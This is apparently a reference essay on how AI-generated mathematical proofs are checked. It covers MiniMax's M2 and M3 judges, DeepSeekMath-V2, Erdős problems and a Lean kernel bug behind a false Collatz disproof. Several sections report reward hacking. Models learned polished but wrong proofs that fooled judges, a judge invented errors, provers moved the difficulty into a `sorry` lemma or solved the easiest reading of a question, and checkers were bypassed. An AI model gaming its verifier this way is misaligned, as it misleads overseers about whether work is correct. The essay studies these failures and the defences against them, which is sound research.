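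The judge made a similar mistake on a problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) about moving coins between six boxes. The model correctly answered that a certain arrangement was possible. The judge called it impossible, on the incorrect grounds that a weighted total of the coins always leaves the same remainder when divided by 2011. One of the permitted moves replaces a coin worth 1 with two coins worth 2 each, which adds 3 to the total. The model's proof still deserved a low mark, because it asserted without justification that a similar total could be adjusted to any value.

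The judge also gave full marks to a proof that relied on a guess about the shape of a tile, which was shown only in a figure missing from the text. The model guessed a 2 × 2 square, partly because this gave the two parts of the question different answers, as it expected.

These examples support the team's conclusion that the training judge gave full marks to bad proofs. But the exact percentages deserve little weight, because they come from a judge that made basic errors in two of the four examples the team chose to publish.

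### Why the evaluation missed it

Chen and colleagues report that the metrics looked healthy for several hundred steps before they looked more closely at the proofs and found a problem. They don't say at which step they noticed it, but the bad proofs from steps 200 to 250 suggest that it began while the metrics still looked good.

The same judge marked the team's private evaluation set, so anything that fooled the judge in training also raised the evaluation score. Testing the judge on a fixed collection of proofs wouldn't have helped much either, because that would have measured how often the judge errs only on those proofs, and M2 was learning to write a different kind.

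MiniMax's comparison with an independent scorer did show the change. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 from the training judge but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training. These percentages are of all sampled proofs, so they don't conflict with a third of the full-marks proofs being wrong. MiniMax later built a dashboard that tracks nine warning signs, including length, templates and hand-waving phrases.

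Researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere also concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics when judging proofs. Their study, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), reports that reinforcement learning improved judges' results on proofs but not their precision on problems with a final answer.

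### How reward rises while correct proofs become rarer

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this kind of failure mathematically. Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and p_H the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct answer. The average reward is then

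p = p_G + p_H.

Training increases p, whichever part the increase comes from. Let q = p_H/p be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The rate at which p_G changes is

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt.

The first term is what correct answers gain from the rise in acceptance, and the second is what they lose as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones. Reward therefore rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

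p dq/dt > (1 − q) dp/dt.

This is mostly routine. Explaining what makes q grow is harder, and the answer depends on what correct and incorrect proofs have in common.

Imagine that training can adjust only two things, how rigorous the model's proofs are and how polished they are. Correct proofs have one unit of each. Wrong proofs that fool the judge have no rigour but three units of polish, and rejected proofs have neither. At the start, 40% of proofs are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 50% are rejected. Solving Moya and colleagues' training equation for this invented case gives:

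| Stage of training | Correct (p_G) | Wrong but accepted (p_H) | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Early | 47% | 26% | 27% | 0.73 |
| Later | 37% | 52% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Late | 26% | 69% | 5% | 0.95 |

Correct proofs become more common at first because training rewards rigour. But it also rewards polish, which the wrong proofs have more of, so correct proofs eventually become less common. The reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only the reward would choose the last model, though the early model writes nearly twice as many correct proofs.

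Moya and colleagues show that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

Here s_G is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of p_G fastest, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding directions for wrong accepted answers and rejected answers. The first term, "leakage", is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour wrong accepted answers even more. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative, and if the directions are held fixed, it grows as wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers.

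In the example, the leakage is 1 and the hack bias is 5q, so wrong proofs gain share however rare they are at first. If there were only one correct proof and one wrong proof, and training could adjust each separately, the terms would be −1 and 2q, and the wrong proof would gain share only if it were already more common than the correct one. A shared style can therefore help a rare trick spread, which fits what MiniMax saw.

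They also prove that nobody can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every problem, answer and score, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Detecting the errors takes outside information, such as audits that reveal whether some accepted answers are right. In an experiment with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. MiniMax's dashboard can show that proofs have changed, but the team needed a second judge to argue that they had got worse, and that judge, unlike the audits in the theory, was sometimes wrong.

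Training against a language-model judge doesn't always cause this problem. It did no harm in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. A program can calculate exactly which reasons matter to each decision, so the explanations can be scored exactly. The study also trained the model against a flawed verifier that checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision. The model learned to cite almost everything, and its score from that verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised it to 0.871.

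The researchers could largely predict the kind of failure by testing a verifier before training. They measured how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its errors were generous or harsh. The amount of damage varied between repeated experiments. Explaining a rule is also much simpler than writing an Olympiad proof, where there are more places a gap can go unnoticed.

### The replacement verifier

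For M3, MiniMax tried to make false acceptances as rare as possible, even if the verifier rejected more correct proofs. The way marks become training signals helps to explain this choice. The program compares each mark R with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the marks for the same problem. Apart from a small constant, it calculates

A = (R − μ)/σ.

Training makes proofs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong. The judge gives seven of them 1 out of 7 but mistakenly gives the eighth full marks. The eighth has an A of about 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so training pushes the model strongly towards the eighth proof even though it is wrong. Now suppose the eighth proof is correct and the judge mistakenly gives it 1. All eight marks are then equal, so the program skips the problem, because MiniMax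 discards groups with little variation. A false rejection does more harm when other attempts get high marks, since it teaches the model to avoid a correct proof.

False rejections aren't always preferable to false acceptances. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of primary-school maths problems in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances. MiniMax had more reason to worry about false acceptances because M2's weren't random, and the model had learned to cause them.

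The new verifier has four layers. The first applies simple rules that give zero to empty, unfinished, repetitive or overlong answers. These rules catch obvious failures, but a length limit would probably not have stopped the visible proof in the coin problem, which had only about 5,300 characters, roughly half the average late in M2's training.

In the second layer, a language model rewrites the proof to remove stock openings, step headings and "Verification" sections, so that the judges can't reward the template. But a model that rewrites a proof may also repair it. MiniMax had a related problem with M3's own checking, where the verifier could fill in a gap and then give the proof credit for it. The company says that some of the largest gains came from making the verifier separate what the proof states from what the verifier has inferred, but gives no figures.

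Three judges then mark the rewritten proof. Two use a marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without one, which should make it harder for a proof to pass by including the expected keywords. The judges run on two different models, though even judges from different companies often make the same errors.

Finally, the verifier takes the lowest of the three marks. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that a similarly cautious approach improved error detection on three collections of contest and university-level problems. Those proofs did not change in response to the verifier, but M3 could learn to write whatever all three judges accept. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the four layers together are still one verifier, though the set of wrong answers it accepts is hopefully smaller.

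The team doesn't report a false-acceptance rate for the new verifier or any ablations (experiments that remove one layer at a time), so it is unclear which layers helped or how much. MiniMax could have repeated for M3 the comparison that showed a rise from 2.9% to 8.0% for M2, but neither the paper nor the blog post gives those figures.

The team also used the verifier's output to teach M3 to find errors and repair proofs. When M3 practised finding errors, 70% of its reward came from listing the same errors as the verifier and 30% from reaching a similar verdict. This saved a lot of human marking, but if the verifier missed a type of error, M3 could learn to make it, overlook it when checking and leave it in when repairing proofs.

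### Contest results

At contest time, MaxProof has M3 write 32 proofs, grade each one four times and keep the lowest mark. It then runs up to ten more rounds. In each round, it picks up to four promising proofs and produces a patched version and a rewritten version of each. It stops early if two proofs have full marks, since a single one might be a false acceptance. M3 then compares the top four in pairs to choose a winner. One problem can take up to 112 proofs and 448 gradings.

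This raised M3's score on the 2025 IMO from 27 to 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the score rose from 26 to 36. Nine of the 12 final proofs received full marks, and an expert review found all nine complete and correct.

That review is the best evidence that the system works, but it covers only proofs that were selected through a long search and passed repeated checks by M3 itself. It doesn't measure how often the four-layer verifier accepted wrong proofs during training. The team also didn't train a version of M3 with the old judge, so the results can't show how much the new verifier contributed.

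M3 may still have some preference for style. On one of the American problems, the search found a proof worth 6 out of 7, but one worth 2 won the final comparison. The team says M3 preferred it "stylistically". Without the search, M3 scored 67 on a benchmark of Olympiad-style proofs, compared with 91 for GPT-5.5. A language model, GPT-5.4, marked that benchmark too.

### What a better judge is worth

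A search like MaxProof's depends on its judge to choose well. By the formula at the beginning of this reference, a judge whose scores have correlation ρ with true quality gives ρ times the benefit of a perfect judge. The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that score and quality are jointly normal, so they are related in the same way for exceptional candidates as for ordinary ones.

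If these assumptions hold, a weak judge needs many more candidates than a perfect judge to achieve the same gain in quality. A perfect judge choosing among four candidates gains about 1.03 standard deviations of quality, and a judge with ρ = 0.5 needs about 32 candidates to match it. Reddy M and Karmakar show that, for very large N, the number needed to match a perfect judge choosing among N candidates grows roughly as N^(1/ρ²), or N⁴ when ρ = 0.5. This approximation is poor for small N: for N = 4 it gives 256, eight times too many.

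MaxProof meets the independence assumption only for its first 32 proofs, because it writes the later ones in response to criticism of earlier ones. Training is a bigger problem for the formula, because a correlation measured before training describes proofs that the model may no longer write.

The formula was also inaccurate in some of Reddy M and Karmakar's own tests. With 4,096 candidates, a simple statistical judge with a correlation of about 0.50 delivered 0.32 of a perfect judge's benefit. With 32 candidates, real language-model judges had a correlation of about 0.12 but delivered 0.74 of the benefit, because they were good at picking the best answers. A version of the formula based on ranks instead of raw scores predicted the language-model results with a median error of about 4%. This version doesn't assume that scores and quality are normally distributed, but it still assumes a particular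 kind of link between their ranks.

They also trained a model against a fixed, learned judge. The judge's scores rose while the true score, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. Updating the judge with real results from 10% of the outputs kept the true score six times as high as with the fixed judge.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and checking the criticisms

DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, also updates its judge as the proof-writing model improves. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge to match experts' marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. They noticed that it could earn a full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the errors it reported. MiniMax's second judge did something similar when it rejected the "unlucky" proof because of a false claim about 9.

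So Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the judge's criticisms were real and justified the mark. The judge's reward became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where the three factors measure whether the judge followed the required format, how close its mark was to the expert's, and how well its criticisms held up. Because the factors are multiplied, a judge that gives the right mark for an invented reason earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives its criticism zero.

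The average quality of the judge's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so part of the gain could come from the judge learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly. Even if the whole gain is real, only the judge's explanations of its marks improved.

The meta-verifier removes some invented criticisms but does little to prevent false acceptance, because it checks only the errors that the judge reports, and a judge that wrongly accepts a proof may report none. DeepSeek's method for labelling new training proofs has the same weakness. The judge reads each proof several times, and the meta-verifier examines any errors it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms none of them, the system labels the proof correct. The next judge can therefore learn to accept flawed proofs when every reading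 misses a flaw or the meta-verifier wrongly dismisses it.

These automatic labels replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they don't give a figure. MiniMax decided against this approach because its own models weren't yet good enough at checking proofs, and used other companies' leading models as judges instead.

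Human experts judged that DeepSeek's system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. For each problem it fully solved, the proof it chose passed all 64 of the system's own checks. On the others, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is good evidence that the method works on contest problems, where experts can compare proofs with known solutions.

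DeepSeek also rewards the proof-writing model for assessing its own work honestly. The proof's mark counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the judge gives a wrong proof zero, the model gets nothing for rating it perfect but up to 0.24 for rating it fatally flawed. If the judge mistakenly gives the same proof full marks, the model can get 1 for rating it perfect but only 0.76 for rating it fatally flawed.

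## The Erdős problems and valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can be correct in every step and still prove something other than what the questioner meant, so even a judge that never accepted a faulty proof could leave a question unanswered. Many examples come from the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, published more than 1,500 papers and left open questions scattered across many sources. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in early 2023, at first for his own use (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The problems on his website have since become a popular test for AI systems, but Erdős wrote them for other mathematicians, who could often guess what he meant.

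### From 700 problems to four new answers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the agent that later entered First Proof, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a Reviser as well as a Generator and a Verifier. The Reviser tries to fix the errors the Verifier finds, and the cycle repeats until the Verifier approves or the attempts reach a preset limit. The team separated checking from writing because the model could often spot flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it.

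Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many answers survived each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
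| Apparently new | 4 |

The mathematicians couldn't settle the other 12 answers, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Most of the first markers weren't specialists in the relevant topics, and the team accepted noisier judgments to produce a shortlist of 27 for its experts quickly. The middle rows are therefore approximate.

Of 200 answers that got past the Verifier, only 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős meant. Perfect checking of the proofs would have removed the 137 flawed answers, but 50 of the remaining 63 answered the wrong question. The run used a Gemini model from November 2025, which the team says was substantially weaker than its January 2026 model, so the share of flawed proofs is probably out of date.

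### The easiest reading of a question

Feng and colleagues observe that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would see at once that nobody intended it. They compare this to reward hacking. Some misreadings were more excusable because the team hadn't given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, so the agent often confused technical terms that have several legitimate meanings.

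An agent with no preference for easy readings could also produce roughly the count of 50 against 13. An agent that misread one question in ten at random would read 630 of the 700 questions as intended. If it solved 2% of those, it would have about 13 valid answers to the intended questions. Misreading would make most of the other 70 questions trivial, so it might solve 70% of them, or 49. Most of its valid answers would be to misread questions because the intended questions are so hard. The team's claim about a preference therefore depends on what its mathematicians saw in the answers rather than on the totals.

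The same thing can happen with any collection of hard problems. Even if only a few of the statements are wrong, those few may make up a large share of what a machine proves.

Sometimes the error was Erdős's own. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. It asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours if linked points must have different colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers. In a stronger version, any n points of the graph must also include a group with no links inside it that contains at least some fixed fraction of the n points.

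Another of Google's internal models answered the stronger version. In its construction, the points are pairs (x, y), with x before y in an enormous ordered set, and each pair (x, y) is linked to every pair (y, z). Any n of these pairs include at least n/4 with no links between them. To see why, we can put each element of the set in A or B by a coin toss, and keep the pairs whose first element is in A and whose second is in B. No two of the kept pairs are linked, because their shared element would have to be in both A and B. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and some outcome of the tosses keeps at least that many.

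The argument about unlinked groups is sound. But the intended question also requires the whole graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and this one has more. Erdős had left out that condition in one paper, and Bloom's site had copied the paper accurately. The team learned of the problem only when it consulted outside experts. (The model's proof also contained an invalid step elsewhere, which the team repaired by adding an assumption, and essentially the same argument had appeared in a 1982 paper that Erdős co-wrote.)

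### The two versions of problem 124

Lean can't protect against this kind of error. Erdős problem 124 is an example. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave it to Aristotle, the company Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, and Aristotle solved it within hours.

The problem starts with a list of whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3. If the bases are d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, they must satisfy

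1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked, in two forms, whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Two problem collections from 1997 | A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li |
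| Extra condition on the bases | None | No factor common to all of them |
| Powers allowed for each base d | 1, d, d², and so on | Only dᵏ and above, for any given k ≥ 1 |

The difference that matters is whether the sums can use the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. If they can, the proof is short. Put all the powers in order of size, and let u be any one of them after the initial 1s. For a base d, let dᵉ be its first power that is at least u. The smaller powers of d add up to

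1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (u − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases shows that the smaller powers always total at least u − 1, because of the condition on the bases. By Brown's criterion, a known result, this is enough to reach every whole number.

The harder version leaves out the 1s. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, the same calculation guarantees a total of only u − 4, so the criterion no longer applies. The condition about common factors also becomes necessary, because if every base were even, every sum would be even. In the easier version, the 1s make odd sums possible.

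Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev saying he believed the Lean statement was a faithful formalisation of a strengthened form of the conjecture on the website. It also quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which nobody noticed until Aristotle solved the weaker problem. If both are right, the kernel accepted a valid proof and the formal statement matched the text, so Comparator would not have flagged a problem.

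Whether this counts as solving an Erdős problem is partly a matter of taste. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Bloom called the result a correct proof of a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source, but added that it appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have known the easy argument and written the question down wrongly, but stressed that this was speculation. The problem had been open for decades, but this didn't mean much because few people had tried it, and Bloom had put it on the site and moved on.

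### Misstated problems in DeepMind's formal search

Six months later, Google DeepMind reported a much larger search of this kind in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The team ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems from Formal Conjectures, a public collection. The system proposes proofs, gets error messages from Lean, and tries again. It solved nine of the problems, and after each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture.

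The errors in Problems 125 and 741(i) came from the word "density". The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to the set. If that share keeps swinging between 20% and 40%, it has no limit, so the set has no natural density. It still has a lower density of 20% and an upper density of 40%.

Problem 125 is to determine whether a certain set has positive density. The set consists of every sum of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s among its base-3 digits and the other with only 0s and 1s among its base-4 digits. Under natural density, the answer is no if the share of whole numbers up to N that are in the set has no limit as N grows. Under lower density, the answer is no only if that share keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, which is harder to prove. The system first solved problems 125 and 741(i) with "density" read as natural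 density. After the wording changed to lower density for problem 125 and upper density for problem 741(i), it solved those versions too.

At least two of the nine solved statements had earlier versions that allowed an unintended answer, a higher rate than one would hope for in a carefully maintained collection. This fits the point about selection, since a misstated problem is more likely to be among the few that a machine can solve. The nine are Lean statements from seven numbered problems. Two of the statements are variants of the main question, and Erdős didn't pose one of those variants.

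The team had less to start from for the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists number sequences and open questions about them. Gemini translated 492 of these questions into Lean. Before attempting each one, the system had to prove "test lemmas", which confirmed that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. The team then reviewed the results by hand and kept 44 proofs whose statements were correctly formalised and previously unproved.

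Another unintended reading came up in a problem about whether two families of functions are the same, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved it for functions whose values are real numbers. Erdős died in 1996 and can't clarify his problems, but Green could, and he then told the team that he had meant complex numbers. The system couldn't immediately prove that version. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, the team wrote a Lean statement that the counterexample worked, and the system proved the statement.

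### How provers alter a problem

A system can also start from the right statement and prove a different one. An and colleagues, who built QED, saw models subtly change a problem and still present a plausible proof. They list five kinds of change. The table applies them to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Change | What the proof establishes instead | Why it is easy |
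|---|---|---|
| Different quantifier | Infinitely many even numbers are the sum of two primes | p + p works for every prime p |
| Stronger assumption | If n is even and n − 3 is prime, then n is the sum of two primes | n = 3 + (n − 3) |
| Weaker conclusion | Every even number greater than 2 is a sum of primes | 2 + 2 + … + 2 |
| Restricted domain | Every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes | A program can check them all |
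| Special case | 100 is the sum of two primes | 3 + 97 |

These examples would fool nobody, but the same changes are hard to see in a technical problem. When ChatGPT chose a different function W for each π in First Proof's Problem 2, it changed a quantifier. An and colleagues regard such changes as reward hacking, and QED compares the two statements word by word to catch them.

AlphaProof Nexus prevents it more directly. The user marks the parts of the Lean file that the system may edit, and a validator confirms that the system hasn't changed the statement. In a sample of failed attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the model still frequently moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't work. In a prose proof, a reader might mistake such a lemma for progress, but Lean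 doesn't count the proof as finished while the `sorry` is there.

Neither safeguard would have helped with problem 124, because Aristotle didn't weaken the statement on the website.

### Proofs that somebody had already published

In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing papers that solved them. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the following month, accurately describes this as locating previously published solutions. It also explains that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were labelled open.

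Finding ten overlooked papers is useful because it saves other people from working on solved problems. But it's a different achievement from proving ten theorems, and you can't distinguish the two by checking the proofs, since a proof copied from a 1980 paper is as valid as a new one.

Nine of Aletheia's 13 answers to the intended questions were already in the literature. In five of these cases, the agent itself pointed to an existing solution. In the other four, it seems to have found its own proof, and people later discovered an earlier one. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős's. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 was one of several Erdős problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro had produced proofs that Aristotle formalised in Lean. The formal proof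 did not help anyone discover that the problem was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 exam for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The number of apparently new answers was once as high as nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, again when outside experts saw the results, and again after publication. Feng and colleagues say that every reduction came from working out what was already in the literature, and none from a mistake in a proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, cites an earlier count of five new answers and eight known ones. It also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include papers that the agent found as well as proofs, and nobody has independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

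A literature search can find an earlier proof but can't rule one out, so the team calls its classification an upper bound on novelty. It thinks it plausible that people had found even the remaining solutions years ago without bothering to publish them. The team also searched the records of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that the agent had directly copied the four rediscovered proofs from their sources. But the model could have absorbed an argument in training, which the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

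Determining whether the results were new and what the problems were intended to mean took the experts longer than anything else in the project, including checking the proofs. Lean does neither of these tasks, so formalisation would still need human experts alongside it.

### Catching a wrong statement

The experts on the AlphaProof Nexus project examined a statement closely after the system had solved it. This saves time, because they have nine statements to review instead of 353, and the solved ones are the most likely to contain a loophole. They can also use the proof to see where to look, as they did with "density". But someone who already has a proof may be tempted to choose whichever reading it fits. The team avoided this with Problems 125 and 741(i) by having the system solve the amended versions as well.

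Fixing the statement before the search stops the prover from changing the question, but any mistake in the statement remains. Epoch AI has a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, chosen by Bloom and already written in Lean, that an AI system must prove or disprove as stated. On problem 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to a post quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

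Proving easy consequences can expose some of these mistakes. If the definition of `IsEven` had 1 in place of 2, as in the earlier example, nobody could prove the test lemma that 3 is not even. Problem 124 would have needed a similar negative test. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, the number 5 isn't a sum of allowed powers in the harder version, but it is in the easier version, as 4 + 1. But only someone who already had the harder version in mind would have thought to test this. Similarly, the test lemmas for number sequences check the definition of the sequence but not the conjecture about it.

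A system can also try to prove the negation of a statement. If it quickly proves either the statement or its negation for a famous open problem, the statement most likely contains a mistake. Joseph Myers proposed something similar in the discussion of problem 124. He wanted someone to run an AI system on everything in Formal Conjectures and report every success, failure and misformalised statement.

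This method misses statements that are defective but still hard to settle. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with Lean statements, rejected Vaught's conjecture for this reason. The conjecture concerns the number of countable structures that can satisfy a given set of logical axioms. In the version that the collection had taken from another source, this number is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. That follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which is the claim that no size lies between those two. No one can disprove the continuum hypothesis from the usual axioms of mathematics, so no one can disprove this version of Vaught's conjecture from them either, even if the stricter form that logicians care about is false.

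Comparing a question with the author's other writings would have caught more of the errors described here. Erdős stated problem 75 correctly in two other papers, and the harder version of problem 124 was in print before the easier one. GPT-5 had already shown that it could find overlooked papers, so an AI system could reasonably look for other versions of a question before trying to answer it.

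## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In the Erdős cases, the proofs that Lean's kernel accepted were valid, and the problems were in the statements. In July 2026, the kernel accepted an incorrect proof. It contained no `sorry` and relied on no suspicious axioms, and a separately written checker also accepted it.

The proof was supposed to refute the Collatz conjecture, a problem nearly a century old. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Extensive testing has found no exception, but nobody has proved that there isn't one.

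### From 25 to 28 July

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had helped write the proof checker Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda, the main external checker, both accepted it.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut Kumar's proof down to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can't be proved, and reported the bug. According to the Lean team's postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the team had a fix ready within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote the fix, and his colleague Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements.

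Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, are also dated 28 July 2026. Five days later, Brossard (2026) wrongly told users in a security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that no stable release had the fix yet. The bug was hard to notice. When Brossard used it to prove 0 = 1 on Lean 4.31.0 with the strictest kernel setting, Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. The advisory lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected, so the bug had probably been there for years.

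### Why a proof of False proves everything

If 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by 3 gives 0 = 3. Zero is even, so 3 is even. In the same way, any two numbers are equal, so every starting number in the Collatz problem is already 1.

In general, if you have proved both a statement A and "not A", you can prove any other statement B. Since A is true, "A or B" is true. But A is also false, so B must be true.

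Lean reaches the same result more directly. To draw a conclusion from a statement, you can show that the conclusion follows for each way the statement could have been proved. There is no way to prove `False`, so there are no cases to check, and any conclusion follows. Mathematicians routinely use this rule in proofs by contradiction, where they derive `False` from a temporary assumption and conclude that the assumption is wrong. The rule causes a problem only when the kernel accepts a proof of `False` that rests on no assumption.

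Kumar's proof therefore had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. He could have used the same bug to "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis. Anyone who doubted the disproof could have shown it was worthless by using the bug to "prove" that the Collatz conjecture is true.

### The arguments the kernel did not check

The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types. The definition of an inductive type specifies every way to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, and a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. Lean writes the type of lists as `List α`, where the parameter α stands for the type of the items.

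In the definition of a nested inductive type, the type itself appears inside another type. For example, a programmer might define a family tree as a person's name and a list of smaller family trees, so "tree" appears inside "list". To check such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands in for "list of trees" and checks the auxiliary type.

Some parameters are "phantom", meaning that the stored data doesn't include them. For example, a type `Length u` could store a number, where `u` is a unit such as metres. Because the unit is part of the type, Lean can stop someone from adding metres to feet, even though the stored data is just the number.

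When the kernel generated its auxiliary type, it dropped anything supplied for a phantom parameter without checking it. The kernel could therefore accept a definition containing an expression that broke Lean's typing rules. Because Lean checks proofs by checking types, an expression with the wrong type can make later checks give wrong results too. Kumar's proof used such an expression to derive `False`.

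The postmortem describes this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's rules forbade the bad expression, but the kernel didn't enforce them in that one place. The fix makes the kernel check the types of these arguments. The notes for a later release candidate describe a stricter rule, which also rejects some definitions whose arguments have valid types but use the type being defined in an unexpected way.

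Someone writing ordinary Lean would not have run into the bug. Lean's frontend, which translates what a user writes into the form the kernel reads, checked these arguments. Kumar's proof bypassed the frontend by metaprogramming, that is, by running code inside Lean that sent a definition directly to the kernel. The kernel is meant to catch mistakes in the frontend, but here the frontend had a check that the kernel lacked. The bug is therefore little reason to doubt the theorems in Mathlib, which people wrote in good faith and mostly in the ordinary way.

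### Why comparator and nanoda didn't help

Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator for proofs that may have been written to mislead. Comparator exports the finished proof from its sandbox as plain data, compares that data with the trusted statement, and rechecks the proof. According to the manual, malicious code in the submission can't reach this recheck.

These steps stop a submission from replacing the theorem with an easier one, adding an axiom or tampering with the kernel while it runs, but they don't correct a mistake in the kernel itself. The bad definition in the Collatz proof was still there after the export, so comparator passed it to a fresh copy of Lean's kernel, which was missing the same check.

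An external checker is meant to cover this gap. Chris Bailey wrote one, nanoda, separately from Lean's kernel and in a different programming language, Rust. It did check the arguments that the kernel skipped. The page for Lean's *Comparator* tool lists nanoda as optional.

But nanoda also had a bug. A projection is an expression that picks out one part of a structured value, such as the first coordinate of a point, and it names the type that the value belongs to. Older versions of nanoda didn't check that name. The Collatz proof had an expression that old nanoda wrongly accepted because of this bug, in the place that Lean's kernel never checked. Each checker would have rejected a proof that relied only on the other's bug, but this proof used both bugs together, so both checkers accepted it.

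According to the postmortem's dates, nanoda's developers fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, and so a few days before Kumar published. Someone who ran the newest nanoda on 25 July should have seen it reject the proof. Brossard's conclusion that independent checking "was not sufficient" is true of the older nanoda, but updating nanoda would have been enough to catch the false proof.

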